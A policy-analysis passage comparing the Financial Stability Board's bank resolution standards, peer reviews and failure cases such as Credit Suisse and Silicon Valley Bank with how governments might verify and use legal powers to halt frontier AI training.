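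The high grade for controls at the data centre also needs careful interpretation, because it covers switches that turn chips off, limits on connections and the classification of work by outside measurements, and Scher and Thiergart consider the last of these difficult. The two papers suggest that inspectors could confirm a complete shutdown of a known site fairly soon, and a partial one much less reliably. An authority that had already made a developer separate training from customer services could shut down whole sites, and would rarely need to confirm a partial shutdown.

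Interviews and protected channels for whistleblowers can also provide evidence. Both have a long history, and Scher and Thiergart expect them to work well. They would be particularly useful for tracking copies of the weights, because measuring chips or electricity doesn't show how many exist. Scher and Thiergart also suggest keeping the weights inside a data centre with very strong security and monitoring it closely. This would have to begin before the halt.

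Most of the methods they review need years of research before use, but they are hopeful that governments could verify many agreements even at short notice, because physical access can often replace missing technology. Chip tracking, however, has to begin before an emergency. Barnett and colleagues warn that it gets harder the longer governments delay, and inspectors who start with an incomplete count cannot fully correct it later.

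### The secrecy objection

A halt plan would be dangerous if it leaked, because a thief could learn where the weights are, a rival how large the next model will be, and a hostile state which hospitals would suffer most from an outage. Governments that use frontier models for defence would be reluctant to show such a plan to anyone, and developers might reasonably doubt that every foreign ministry could keep it confidential.

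Banks raised a milder version of the problem, because news that an authority is preparing for a bank's failure can start a run. KA 7.6 requires each authority to have the legal capacity to share plans and other information with foreign authorities that need them, provided the information is adequately protected. KA 7.7 requires states to protect the information they receive. KA 12.1 bars laws and policies that impede appropriate exchange of information, but it allows states to restrict especially sensitive information to top officials.

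The FSB's guidance gives more specific rules for confidential information that authorities share with each other. Recipients may use the information only for work on resolution and may show it only to staff who need it. They may not pass it on without the express consent of the authority that supplied it, unless a court or legislature compels them. In that case, they should resist as far as the law permits. National law should exempt the information from freedom-of-information requests and punish breaches of confidentiality. If a recipient meets these conditions, an authority should not refuse to share information on grounds of confidentiality.

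This is a fairly good answer for a developer's dealings with its own government. Banks also have trade secrets, and the law still requires them to hand over the data. An AI authority could obtain the full plan in the same way and give each host only the part it needs. State B would learn about the training run on its territory, and state C about the copy it holds. Other governments might receive only chip counts, drill results and confirmation that a plan exists.

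Confidentiality rules offer much weaker protection between rival states. A penalty for leaking does not deter an official whose own government wants the information, and nobody can undo the theft of model weights. Political relations can also break down. By agreement, Russian authorities no longer take part in meetings of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), and the FSB's table of national regimes still uses 2021 information for Russia.

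Some technical methods would let states verify a halt with less trust in each other. Scher and Thiergart describe data centres that all parties consider secure, where inspectors could repeat part of a declared computation to check it. They also describe protected areas of a chip that run only code both sides have approved and reveal neither side's data. But such data centres would be hard to establish, and existing chips may not withstand attacks by a determined state. The methods that protect secrets best are therefore the least mature. Two rival governments that wanted a halt this year would have to allow inspections by each other, which could start now but reveal the most secrets, or accept less proof.

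## Peer reviews and what they found

A government deciding whether to adopt a common standard for halting AI needs to know which other governments have the legal power to order a halt, well before inspectors at a data centre can report whether one is in force. The FSB has gathered similar information about bank laws since 2012, mostly by asking its members and comparing their answers.

### How the reviews work

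Peer review is an obligation of FSB membership. The FSB's *Monitoring Implementation of Reforms* lists resolution among six priority areas for this work. A committee of members, the Standing Committee on Standards Implementation, oversees the work.

The FSB's *Thematic Review on Resolution Regimes* (2013) was the first peer review to cover the Key Attributes. Member authorities answered a questionnaire that mostly followed the criteria in a draft of the assessment methodology. A review team then compared the answers with the standard and drafted a report. Martin Gruenberg of the FDIC led the team, which included officials from eleven jurisdictions, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank. A steering group on resolution and the standing committee discussed the draft, and the FSB published the report with recommendations. The review covered every member, so all the national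 officials on the team came from jurisdictions under review.

The FSB also invited public comments for its *Thematic Peer Review on Public Sector Backstop Funding Mechanisms* (2026). It set out the terms of reference on 23 February, closed comments on 31 March and published the report on 9 October, seven and a half months after setting the terms.

A thematic review compares all members on one subject. The FSB has three other ways of following the Key Attributes:

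- Country reviews examine one member at a time. Twelve of them have included resolution, and almost all of those dealt only with banks.
- A yearly table shows which powers each member has, largely on the basis of its own report.
- The IMF and the World Bank look at crisis management when they examine a country's financial system, and they recommend improvements.

The FSB expected the IMF and the World Bank to go further and formally assess whether states comply with the Key Attributes, using the 2016 methodology. According to the FSB's *G20 Implementation Monitoring Review* (2025), nobody has done so since the methodology was settled. The general examinations have still found weaknesses, particularly in cross-border bail-in and in the supply of cash to banks in resolution.

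### The results of 2013 and 2016

The first review used information from December 2012, little more than a year after the FSB adopted the standard. Every jurisdiction could use at least some of the KA 3 powers on banks, but few had given an administrative authority the full set. Very few could both write down a failing bank's debts and convert them into shares. Most had no explicit rule requiring recovery and resolution plans, and most authorities could not order a bank to reorganise itself solely to make resolution easier.

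The reviewers also found that states disagreed about what a resolution regime was. Many reported that their ordinary supervisory powers already achieved some of the standard's aims. This made it hard to say how closely national laws matched the Key Attributes, and the FSB promised clearer guidance. It also recommended nine changes to its members' laws and a standard template for reporting progress.

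The second review, published in March 2016, covered eight of the powers in KA 3.2, including bail-in, in 24 jurisdictions. Seven jurisdictions had all eight: France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain, Britain and Switzerland. The United States lacked only an explicit power to make group companies continue their services. Australia, Canada, Japan, Korea, Mexico and Singapore each lacked two or three, and the other ten had four or fewer. According to the detailed annex, Hong Kong, India and Saudi Arabia had only one, the power to replace managers.

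Bail-in was among the rarest powers. The annex lists eight jurisdictions with it and 16 without. The review's other figure, ten, is the number that would still have lacked bail-in if every reform then out for consultation or before a legislature had passed.

Progress had slowed since 2013. Most of the improvement came from one European Union directive, which the six members then in the EU had written into national law. The reviewers did not check how faithfully they had done so. Thirteen jurisdictions reported further reforms, generally without saying when these would take effect. The Financial Stability Board asked members to report by December 2016 what they had done or planned to do about the gaps.

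The reviewers did not accept every claim they received. Japan's authorities said they could achieve the economic effect of a bail-in by moving a bank's functions to a bridge bank and liquidating the rest. The reviewers replied that it was unclear whether this would convert creditors' claims into shares, as KA 3.5 requires, and left Japan's entry without a mark. Saudi Arabia's central bank interpreted a broad article of its banking law as allowing bridge banks and write-downs. It had never used the article for either purpose, so no court had considered the interpretation. The reviewers reported the claim in a footnote and did not credit Saudi Arabia with the powers.

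These footnotes are probably the most useful part of the review for anyone designing a similar one. They include both the state's argument and the reviewers' doubt, so readers can see the disagreement and judge it for themselves, which a simple yes or no would not have allowed.

### The 2019 review and the yearly table

By 2016, 17 jurisdictions required banks to write recovery plans, and 13 were preparing resolution plans. The FSB reviewed planning again in 2019 and found that states had made less progress on funding, on cross-border cooperation and on valuation, which an authority needs to decide how much debt to write down. In October 2025, the FSB said its 2016 and 2019 findings were still largely relevant.

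The latest yearly table shows the position on 30 September 2025. It covers 25 jurisdictions, the 24 from 2016 and Sweden, and eight elements of bank regimes:

- powers to transfer a bank's business;
- powers to set up a bridge bank;
- bail-in;
- the suspension of early termination rights;
- powers over holding companies;
- recovery planning;
- resolution planning;
- powers to make a bank reorganise.

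Each element counts as implemented, partially implemented or not implemented in a jurisdiction's law. "Partially implemented" means the authority can use the power only in limited circumstances.

The notes show how differently states have carried out the same element. China and Singapore, which had no bail-in power in 2016, now have one that covers mainly subordinated debt (debt that ranks behind a bank's other borrowing). India's transfer powers do not extend to state-owned banks. Saudi Arabia passed a resolution law in December 2020, but the rules to complete it were still pending almost five years later. The note on Japan's substitute for bail-in is nearly the same as in 2016, so Japan and the FSB appear to still disagree about it.

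Korea shows why plans are weak evidence. In 2016, the reviewers expected its published reforms to add a bail-in power, but the Financial Stability Board's September 2025 table still listed the power as a reform under development. Brazil and Türkiye were also still working on theirs.

The table also leaves out most of the standard. It covers parts of KA 1, 3, 4, 10 and 11 and nothing from the other seven, which include the independence of the resolution authority (KA 2) and the protection of creditors (KA 5). A state that fails on both could still appear to have implemented everything. A formal assessment under the methodology would catch this, but nobody has made one.

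### The Quarles review

In 2025, South Africa, then holding the G20 presidency, asked the FSB to examine how well it monitors its members. Randal Quarles, a former FSB chair, led the review with four senior officials. One of them, Ryozo Himino of the Bank of Japan, also chaired the standing committee that oversees the monitoring. The interim report of October 2025 relied on information the FSB and other bodies had already published.

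Quarles found "a concerning trend of delayed or stalled implementation in recent years" across the G20's financial reforms. The crisis management groups and cooperation agreements for the largest banks were broadly in place by 2023, and he counted them among the successes. The full set of resolution powers existed mainly in a few large financial centres, such as the EU, Britain and the United States. Many other jurisdictions had worked on plans and assessments instead, and some said they did not intend to introduce the missing powers.

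According to the report, the FSB's data do not show which states have carried out all twelve Key Attributes, because the FSB monitors only selected elements. The regular assessments of individual banks do not fill this gap because they cover firms rather than states, and the authorities' answers vary in quality. Quarles could find no source that gave him confidence in the extent of reform for clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets.

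He suggested recalculating the Resolution Reform Index, which the FSB introduced in a 2021 evaluation. The index is based on whether a jurisdiction has a resolution regime, whether it has adopted policies that make its systemic banks easier to resolve, and how it allocates losses. In 2021 it showed significant progress in the home jurisdictions of the G-SIBs and incomplete reforms in several others. Calculating it regularly would make it easier to see whether progress has stalled, but would not show whether the underlying information was accurate.

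Three months after the interim report, the FSB wrote in its 2025 Resolution Report that "most jurisdictions have aligned their resolution regimes" with the Key Attributes, though it also acknowledged gaps in the full set of powers. This is compatible with Quarles's account if "aligned" means that a state has the main elements, but someone who read only the summary would get a much more favorable impression than Quarles gives.

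The FSB expected a final report in 2026, with an assessment of its monitoring tools. In March it said the next phase would look for the causes of the slowdown (FSB). The recent announcements in the FSB's *Press Releases* at the end of October 2026 did not include a final report.

### The funding review of 2026

Bail-in can restore a bank's capital, but depositors may keep withdrawing money until they trust the bank again. When the bank's own cash and the industry's funds run out, a government or central bank can lend to the bank temporarily and recover any loss later. The FSB calls this a public sector backstop. Quarles noted that the IMF and the World Bank had found gaps in funding as early as 2018, and that the FSB had still not monitored KA 6 comprehensively.

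The October 2026 review covered 19 jurisdictions and was stricter than its predecessors. It gave each jurisdiction a grade, whereas in 2016 the FSB had said that it was not assessing compliance. The countries of the EU's banking union, which share a resolution fund, received one grade together.

Fewer than half of the jurisdictions had funding that was clearly defined, large enough and quickly available, according to The Standard's *Global watchdog urges authorities to close gaps in emergency funding for failing banks*. Amar Ujala's *डूबते बैंकों को बचाने की व्यवस्था कैसी?* lists the grades. The table compares them with the number of powers each jurisdiction had in 2016.

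| Powers in 2016, out of eight | Compliant in 2026 | Largely compliant | Materially non-compliant | Non-compliant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | Britain | None | EU banking union (including France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Spain), Switzerland | None |
| Seven | United States | None | None | None |
| Five or six | Japan | Canada, Korea, Mexico, Singapore | Australia | None |
| Four or fewer | Hong Kong | South Africa | Brazil, China, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Türkiye | Argentina, India |

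Of the seven jurisdictions that had every power in 2016, only Britain was graded fully compliant on funding ten years later. Hong Kong, which had one power in 2016, received the same grade. New laws passed between the two reviews explain some of this, and the reviews measured different things. But a European authority with a complete set of legal powers might still not find enough cash to use them on a very large bank.

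The banking union did well on some elements but received the same overall grade as Türkiye, which failed on every element. Realtid's *EU:s krisfond får underbetyg* reports that the union's fund received top marks for protecting taxpayers and for discouraging banks from relying on the money, and that it could pay out quickly. But the fund was too small, with just over 81 billion euros and no prepared route to public money beyond that. It could try to borrow on the market, but the FSB would not assume that investors would lend enough, fast enough, to an unrated borrower in a crisis. Governments had negotiated a reserve loan of up to 68 billion euros, but Italy had not ratified it, and the FSB counted only arrangements already in law.

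Switzerland had lent heavily under an emergency decree when Credit Suisse collapsed in 2023, but a permanent backstop was still before its parliament. Its low grade reflects the lack of an ordinary law for such lending and is little guide to whether the government would lend again.

Argentina's central bank rejected its grade, arguing that the country's banks have more capital than the international average and meet the liquidity standards. That may be true, but the FSB was asking where the money would come from if such a bank failed anyway. Dünya's *FSB'den 19 ülkeye uyarı* points out that even a top grade covers only this one mechanism and does not mean that a country's banking system is sound.

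### What reviewers can learn from a statute

Reviewers can establish with fair confidence that a law exists and what it permits, but finding out whether an authority could carry it out is much harder. The FSB acknowledged this in 2013, when it wrote that nobody could verify operational capacity, such as expert staff and adequate resources, "in a desktop exercise such as the peer review". It left the question to on-site assessments by the IMF and the World Bank. Those institutions have not made the formal assessments, so the limitation remains.

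Above the yearly table, the FSB warns readers not to conclude from a listed power that resolution "will necessarily be effective", and adds that a state without the power may still manage an effective resolution. Switzerland's loans in 2023 show that a determined government can sometimes create the authority it needs in an emergency.

Willingness is harder still to assess. In 2016, nine jurisdictions had an explicit power to make a healthy bank reorganise so that it would be easier to resolve, and none reported having used it. The banks may have made the changes when asked, or the authorities may have preferred to avoid a dispute. The questionnaire could not establish which, and the two explanations suggest very different behaviour by the authorities in a crisis.

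The FSB's view that the remaining gaps lie in execution rather than policy fits the 2026 results fairly well. The international rule on funding had existed for years, but states had not prepared the money. The FSB's view is too generous, however, if it suggests that legislation is finished. In several jurisdictions, parliament has still not enacted a necessary power, and calling this a problem of execution makes it sound more technical than it is.

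### What an AI review could copy

A review of AI halt powers could use much of this procedure. Officials would send governments a questionnaire based on the standard's outcomes, and a team from several states would draft a report that named each state and gave reasons for its findings. They should also adopt the 2026 review's rule of counting only measures already in force. Otherwise, states could spend years getting credit for bills that never pass.

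The questions should be specific enough that a vague answer is obvious. For example, the team could ask whether the authority could have stopped a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP on a particular day last month. The government would have to name the statute, the official who would have signed the order, the company that would have received it and the date of the last drill. The table gives some hypothetical answers and the conclusions a careful reviewer could draw from them.

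| A government's answer | What a reviewer could conclude |
|---|---|
| The trade ministry could probably use its emergency powers. | No credit until the government shows a sufficient legal basis. |
| Parliament has passed a halt law, but the ministry is still drafting the rules under it. | The power is not yet usable. |
| The law is in force and the authority has staff. | The power exists on paper. |
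| In a drill, the authority stopped a run in 20 minutes while foreign officials watched. | The authority can stop that kind of run at that site if the operator cooperates. |
| The authority has stopped a run that the developer wanted to continue. | The government was willing to use the power at least once. |

The yearly table of an AI standard should also list the limits on the authority. If it listed only powers, governments could improve their position by adding powers but not by letting a court review them. The FSB's table lists only powers, although the consequences are less serious for banks.

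Counting powers would also be misleading because some powers are indispensable. A state with seven of the eight illustrative powers would score 88 per cent, but if it lacked the power to lock model weights, its developers could copy a finished model out of the country during a halt. An average would make this state look better than one with modest powers that cover every necessary step. Reviewers should publish a separate grade for each power, as in the funding review, and let a gap in an indispensable one determine the overall result.

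The first three thematic reviews appeared three years apart, and the fourth came seven years after the third. This would be too slow for AI. The funding review suggests that a team can examine a single subject in under eight months, so an annual cycle seems feasible if each review is narrow. Updates to the table would also need to be faster. The FSB published its table for the end of September 2025 on 21 January 2026, 113 days later. The cluster in the earlier example could complete almost four runs of 10²⁶ FLOP in that time. Such a delay matters for compute thresholds and for the list of sites where an authority has tested its orders, though it hardly matters for statutes, which may stay the same for years.

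### Where self-reporting would fail

Bank authorities also have reasons to overstate their powers in a peer review, but a bank failure eventually exposes a missing power. Governments might go many years without ordering an AI halt, so a false answer could go uncorrected that long. They would also have stronger reasons to give one. A government could overstate its powers to persuade a rival to restrain its own developers, or understate them to keep allies from asking why it had failed to act.

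Old and broadly worded laws would be especially hard for reviewers to assess. Saudi Arabia's reading of its banking law was public, and the reviewers could see that nobody had tested it, but a government might rely on national security powers whose use it keeps secret. In the spring of 2026, a reviewer who looked only for an AI halt law would have missed the export controls that the American government used against Anthropic's models that June, but accepting export controls as equivalent would have given the United States credit for a power without the necessary limits.

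The clearest remedy is to check some of the answers on site. The FSB depended on other institutions for this, and the boards of the IMF and the World Bank had to approve the assessments. The founding text of an AI standard could set a date for the first on-site assessments and provide the money for them. Each state would have to agree to at least one drill in front of outsiders before it could receive the top grade. A drill might not show whether the government was willing to order a halt, but it would reveal if the authority had no working contact at the data centre.

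Choosing the outsiders would be difficult. The bank review of 2013 drew on eleven jurisdictions, all with their own banks and supervisors. Only a few states have frontier developers, and other governments would be least willing to admit those states' experts to a data centre. Experts from elsewhere would be easier to accept but might not know what to look for. Dividing the work may be sensible. Lawyers from any member could examine the statutes and safeguards, and a small permanent staff with technical training, employed by no government, could observe the drills.

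Publication could also help developers avoid a halt, because a list of states that cannot stop a training run or lock model weights would show them where to go. The same list puts pressure on those states to change their laws, and their neighbours need it to decide which host countries to trust. A compromise would be to publish the legal findings in full but give the details of failed drills only to participating authorities, with a deadline for repairs. After the deadline, the reviewers would publish the grade even if the state objected. A determined developer could find most legal gaps without the review because statutes are usually public, but the name of a storage site that failed to respond would be new information.

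## Whether the powers were used when banks failed

Peer reviewers can read a bank law, but officials show how they will use it only when a bank fails. The Financial Stability Board's yearly resolution report lists selected cases since 2016 in which a bank with assets over 10 billion dollars entered resolution or received public assistance. The latest edition lists 19 banks and describes each case in a few lines without classifying it, so the groups in this table are a judgement based on those descriptions.

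| How the authorities dealt with the bank | Number | Banks |
|---|---|---|
| Public aid without resolution | 9 | Credit Suisse (Switzerland); Monte dei Paschi, Popolare di Vicenza, Veneto Banca, Carige (Italy); NORD/LB (Germany); Hengfeng, Jinzhou, Harbin (China) |
| Resolution with public capital | 3 | Otkritie, Promsvyazbank, B&N (Russia) |
| Official takeover or reconstruction with public support | 2 | Baoshang (China), Yes Bank (India) |
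| Resolution with an exception protecting all depositors, paid for by other banks | 2 | Silicon Valley Bank, Signature (United States) |
| Resolution with no public money listed | 3 | Banco Popular (Spain), First Republic (United States), two subsidiaries of Sberbank Europe |

Authorities used resolution, or something close to it, on ten of the 19 banks, and public money supported 14. The list understates public support because it leaves out emergency lending by central banks and programmes for the whole sector.

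Differences in legal powers explain little about which failing banks went into resolution. Seven of the banks were based in Italy, Germany, Spain and Switzerland, which all had the full set of eight powers in the FSB's 2016 review, but only one of the seven, Banco Popular, went into resolution. The United States lacked one of the eight powers, yet all three of its failing banks went into resolution. The FDIC has closed banks for generations, and that practice may matter as much as the law.

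Some of the other six were doubtful candidates for resolution. Carige, for example, received guarantees available only to solvent banks. But the European Central Bank declared Popolare di Vicenza and Veneto Banca failing or likely to fail in 2017. The Single Resolution Board decided that resolving them was not in the public interest, so Italy liquidated them under national law, with 4.8 billion euros in cash and up to 12 billion in guarantees. The public-interest test is supposed to restrain the resolution authority, but here it led to the use of public money.

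The Board's chair, Dominique Laboureix, defends such restraint in the SRB's *SRM 10th anniversary Conference Report* (2026). He values decisions not to resolve a bank as highly as successful resolutions, because they show that the Board keeps its powers for cases with no other viable option. An option the Board considers viable can still be expensive for a national treasury.

### Banco Popular and Silicon Valley Bank

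Banco Popular had assets of 147 billion euros when the European Central Bank found it failing or likely to fail in June 2017. The Single Resolution Board put it into resolution and sold it overnight to Santander for one euro. Shareholders and holders of subordinated debt bore the losses.

Banco Popular is the best example of the standard working as intended, but Santander was able to take over the whole bank at once. None of the 19 descriptions is of a bank that authorities recapitalised by turning bondholders into shareholders and then kept open on its own. Authorities plan to do this with many of the largest banks if they fail, but have not yet tried it on one.

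Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a Californian bank for technology companies and their investors, had 209 billion dollars of assets. According to the FSB's *2023 Bank Failures* (2023), SVB announced on 8 March 2023 that it had sold about 21 billion dollars of securities at a loss of about 1.8 billion. Customers withdrew over 40 billion dollars the next day and were due to withdraw another 100 billion the morning after. California's regulator closed the bank on 10 March and put the FDIC in charge.

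The FDIC first handled Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) with the method that cost its insurance fund least. It moved the insured deposits to a new bank and told uninsured depositors that they would get part of their money within a week and a certificate for the rest. By Sunday, Signature Bank in New York was also failing, and officials feared that uninsured depositors would run from similar banks. The boards of the FDIC and the Federal Reserve asked the Treasury Secretary to invoke an exception for systemic risk. The FDIC then protected every depositor at both banks and moved the business to bridge banks. Two weeks later, it sold all of SVB's deposits and loans. It estimated that protecting SVB's uninsured deposits cost 14.2 billion dollars, which other banks have to repay through a special levy.

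The authorities therefore used their powers against shareholders, managers and bondholders, but dropped the plan to impose losses on large depositors after two days. The FSB concludes that the authorities did not bail out unsecured creditors, but this is true only if depositors are not counted among them. It concedes that the exception for depositors could encourage risk-taking, and that depositors at a smaller bank might not receive the same protection.

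The Bank of England also changed its plan. On Friday 10 March it announced that SVB's British subsidiary would enter an insolvency procedure, but by Monday it had used its resolution powers to sell the bank to HSBC for one pound. British officials could change course legally because the law already gave them several options.

### Credit Suisse and the resolution that stayed in the drawer

Credit Suisse was the first G-SIB to fail since the FSB began listing them. In October 2022, clients withdrew up to 15 billion francs a day, which the bank could pay because it held 230 billion francs of liquid assets. A second run began on 15 March 2023, days after SVB closed. On Sunday 19 March, FINMA, the Swiss supervisor and resolution authority, considered the bank no longer viable because it was running out of cash, although its capital was still above the required level.

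The Swiss authorities had rejected nationalisation early, which left two options for Credit Suisse, a merger with its larger rival UBS or a resolution led by FINMA. The two banks agreed to merge that Sunday. FINMA says it would otherwise have ordered the resolution the same day. The table compares the two options, using details from the FSB report.

| | Merger with UBS | Prepared resolution |
|---|---|---|
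| Shareholders | Received UBS shares worth 3 billion francs | Would have lost everything |
| Additional Tier 1 (AT1) bonds, 16 billion francs | Lost everything | Would have lost everything |
| Bail-in bonds, over 50 billion francs | Untouched | Would have become shares |
| Public support | Two central bank facilities of up to 100 billion francs each, one with a state guarantee, and a 9-billion guarantee for UBS | One central bank facility of 100 billion francs with a state guarantee |
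| Emergency legislation | For the liquidity, and to bypass both banks' shareholders | For the liquidity |
| Position on Monday | Soon to be part of UBS | Independent, with new managers and capital of about 44 per cent of risk-weighted assets |

Credit Suisse's clients had left even though the bank had adequate capital, so more capital might not have brought them back. The merger let officials announce on Monday that a stronger bank would take over. Officials also feared that losses on so many bonds would spread through markets already nervous about the American failures. FINMA regards resolution as a last resort, to be used only when no other measure would stabilise the bank equally well.

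Outsiders were less worried about the markets. The FSB's working group interviewed 13 large investors in July 2023. They had generally expected a resolution with losses for bondholders, and saw Credit Suisse's failure as a result of its own long-standing problems. Most people interviewed by a Swiss expert group also thought a global crisis much less likely than the central bank and the finance ministry did. But all these interviews took place after the danger had passed, with people who did not have to make the decision that weekend.

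The Swiss parliament's committee of inquiry agreed with the officials. According to the Swiss Federal Council, the committee concluded in December 2024 that the takeover was better than the alternatives the authorities had examined and had averted a worldwide financial crisis.

### What the crisis management group achieved

The crisis management group had begun meeting intensively in the summer of 2022, well before the final run. In November and again in March, FINMA valued the bank for a bail-in. It had needed seven to ten days to carry out a resolution, and it cut this to five. It also shared English translations of its German drafts so that host authorities could prepare to recognise a measure affecting bonds under English law. The group's members received near-final documents on the morning of Saturday 18 March, and the host authorities confirmed they were ready to support the resolution.

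Some important authorities were missing from the group at first. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and New York's banking regulator were not invited until November 2022. The SEC then took some time to join because its commissioners had to accept the group's cooperation agreement.

The SEC mattered because American investors held a significant portion of Credit Suisse's bail-in bonds. Under US law, converting a bond into a share is a sale of securities, even if Swiss or English law governs the bond. The issuer must either register the new shares, which requires a prospectus and audited accounts, or qualify for an exemption. The most likely exemption applies if the same company issued the bonds and the shares, only existing bondholders receive the shares, and nobody earns a commission for soliciting them. The SEC does not confirm an exemption in advance, so the bank must rely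 on its lawyers' opinion. The bank must also give investors accurate information about its finances after the bail-in, which SEC staff thought would be difficult to compile over a weekend.

FINMA had worked out an approach that it expected to satisfy both Swiss and US law. The FSB says its review found no material remaining obstacles to resolution, but the same report records the SEC staff's view that a bail-in would have faced legal challenges. No court has tested either opinion. The merger also had to comply with US securities law, but UBS had nearly three months to do this. It filed its prospectus and completed the deal on 12 June, whereas a bail-in has to take effect before the markets open on Monday.

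### Two readings of the same weekend

The FSB maintains that the preparations gave the Swiss authorities "an executable alternative" and showed that the standard is sound. On this reading, the authorities could negotiate from a stronger position because they had a fallback if the merger talks failed, and UBS could not assume that the state would accept any terms. Planning also helped the merger directly, because the government could introduce the guaranteed liquidity quickly using a law that officials had already drafted.

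The documents, the valuations and the host authorities' statements support the claim that the resolution was ready. There is less evidence that having it ready improved the deal with UBS. The state still gave UBS a guarantee against losses and let Credit Suisse's shareholders keep 3 billion francs that a resolution would have taken from them. The FSB was also judging its own standard, and it consulted the authorities involved while writing its assessment.

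Others concluded that the standard had failed its largest test. Weder di Mauro (2024), in *Still Too Big To Fail*, notes that choosing a state-supported takeover raised concerns about whether the whole regime could be applied. BusinessLIVE's *Switzerland was right to back Credit Suisse rescue plan, report notes* (2023) quotes the Swiss finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, as saying that a globally active systemic bank "cannot simply be wound up". A law that allows such a bank to be wound up is of limited use if a finance minister believes it can't be done. The prepared resolution, which followed the standard, also needed an emergency decree, because it depended on 100 billion francs of liquidity that no existing law provided.

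Despite officials' reluctance, the bail-in might have worked as well as the state-backed rescue did, with bondholders providing the capital. Credit Suisse repaid the state-guaranteed loans by the end of May 2023, and UBS gave up the loss guarantee in August.

The standard probably gave officials a credible fallback, but not an option they preferred to a rescue. This is a serious failure, because the standard was meant to make rescues unnecessary. Concern about losses to small investors does not explain the preference, since Credit Suisse had no known retail holders of its bail-in bonds.

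### The bill for improvising

The merger cost taxpayers little but led to a long legal dispute. The merger reversed the order of losses that KA 5 requires. Holders of AT1 bonds, which banks issue to absorb losses in a crisis, lost everything, while shareholders received something.

In October 2025, the Swiss Federal Administrative Court ruled that FINMA's order to write off these bonds lacked a sufficient legal basis, according to Mondaq's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds*. FINMA and UBS appealed, and the bonds remain worthless until the Federal Supreme Court decides. Clancy and Wilkes (2025), in *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse's AT1 debt*, report that the ruling could leave UBS liable for billions or for nothing. The appeal was still pending in October 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Bankers Lose Final Bid to Win Back Bonuses at Swiss Top Court*.

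Bondholders have also sued abroad. In July 2026, a US appeals court dismissed a claim for about $370 million because Switzerland had acted as a regulator and was therefore immune, according to Bluewin's *U.S. Court of Appeals Dismisses AT1 Lawsuit Against Switzerland*. Khosa's *Credit Suisse AT1 Bonds* (2026) explains that Japanese investors have brought a separate claim to international arbitration under a trade agreement. Khosa's law firm is organising similar claims, which is a reason for some caution about its optimism.

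Legal reform has also been slow. The FSB's *Peer Review of Switzerland* (2024) credited the country with important progress since 2011, but recommended more resources for supervision, stronger powers to intervene early and better rules for resolution. According to RTÉ, it also asked for clear indicators of when a bank is no longer viable. In June 2025, the Swiss government proposed stricter capital rules for banks with foreign subsidiaries, wider resolution options, personal accountability for senior managers, and fines.

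FINMA approved UBS's recovery plan in November 2026. It believes that a bail-in of UBS would work, but only with extensive public liquidity, according to Moneycab's *Finma genehmigt Stabilisierungsplan der UBS*. It also wants a secure legal basis for two alternatives, an orderly sale of the whole bank and a series of partial sales, to avoid relying on emergency law next time. The proposals on crisis planning were still out for consultation more than three and a half years after Credit Suisse collapsed.

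### How officials might avoid ordering an AI halt

The bank cases suggest that a government could enact a full list of AI halt powers and still not use them. In 2023, the Swiss authorities had the law, the documents and the foreign support they needed, but chose a measure whose immediate consequences looked less severe. With a dangerous AI model, a government would probably be tempted to accept a promise from the developer instead, such as a voluntary pause, a smaller release or extra monitoring. Accepting a promise has no immediate downside for the government, which would not have to defend it on appeal.

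It may also be the right decision, since a halt should be used only if milder measures won't work. But the bank substitutes at least ended the run. A developer's promise can leave the dangerous activity going, and officials may be unable to check whether the developer is keeping it.

Nearly every resolution described here also depended on a buyer. Santander, HSBC, JPMorgan and others took over the failed banks' customers and staff, so officials could announce a new owner along with the failure. An authority that halts an AI system can announce only the halt.

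Another difference is that a bank run makes it clear that officials must act, and by when. By Sunday evening everyone involved knew that Credit Suisse could not open on Monday without help. Suppose instead that officials see a 2 per cent chance that a model will cause 50 billion dollars of damage, an expected loss of 1 billion dollars. Idling the 100,000 chips from the earlier example for 30 days would cost 144 million dollars, at 2 dollars per chip-hour. The halt looks worthwhile even if lost business multiplies its cost several times. But in 98 cases out of 100 the model would have caused no damage, and the officials would have to defend an expensive order that had prevented nothing.

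An AI law could set the missing deadline, so that officials could still decline to act but could not do so simply by waiting. Once a trigger is met, the authority would have to decide within, say, 72 hours whether to order a halt. If it chose a milder measure, it would have to record its reasons and put the developer's promise into a binding order, so that inspectors could check compliance.

The law should also include the milder measures officials are likely to want. The Bank of England could lawfully change course over a weekend, and FINMA is now asking for more options to gain similar flexibility. An authority that can order only a complete halt will either do nothing or look for another law, as the US government did in June 2026 when it used export controls against Anthropic.

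Routine use of halt powers might do the most to make an authority willing to use them. FDIC staff had practised setting up bridge banks and had run exercises on hypothetical failures, so they could set one up for SVB with little planning specific to that bank. An AI authority could build similar experience by ordering halts of a few hours or days after minor breaches of isolation. Developers would object to the interruptions, and courts would have to guard against halts being used to harass them. But an authority is likely to hesitate if its first order concerns the country's most valuable company.

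### When the target is a profitable champion

Authorities would probably be more reluctant to halt a frontier AI developer than to resolve a failing bank. The bank's shareholders have by then lost most of their money, and its managers have lost their credibility. A developer facing a halt might have neither problem. It could have rising profits, many pension funds among its investors and ministries among its customers. It could also argue, with more force than Credit Suisse could, that rivals abroad would use the halt to catch up.

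The dispute over UBS is the closest recent test in banking, because UBS is healthy and is now Switzerland's only global bank. The government wants UBS to back its foreign subsidiaries fully with its own highest-quality capital. In September 2026, the upper house voted by 29 to 16 to require 90 per cent instead, according to APA's *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament* (2026). A lower-house committee agreed on 24 November by 13 votes to 12. According to Reuters' *Schweizer Parlamentsausschuss fordert dickere UBS-Kapitalpuffer* (2026), the whole package would require 18 billion dollars of extra capital, and UBS is studying whether to move its headquarters abroad. The full lower house could decide in December, but if it changes the rules, the dispute will continue into 2027 (Reuters' *Swiss parliamentary committee backs 90% capital plan for UBS*).

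So far, politicians have resisted the bank more firmly than its size would suggest, though they softened the government's proposal and one committee vote could have reversed the result. They could also point to a recent disaster. An AI authority that acted in time would have no disaster to point to, and its order would stop work immediately instead of raising the cost of doing business. A developer's threat to leave might be less convincing than a bank's, because the developer would need another state with enough chips and electricity.

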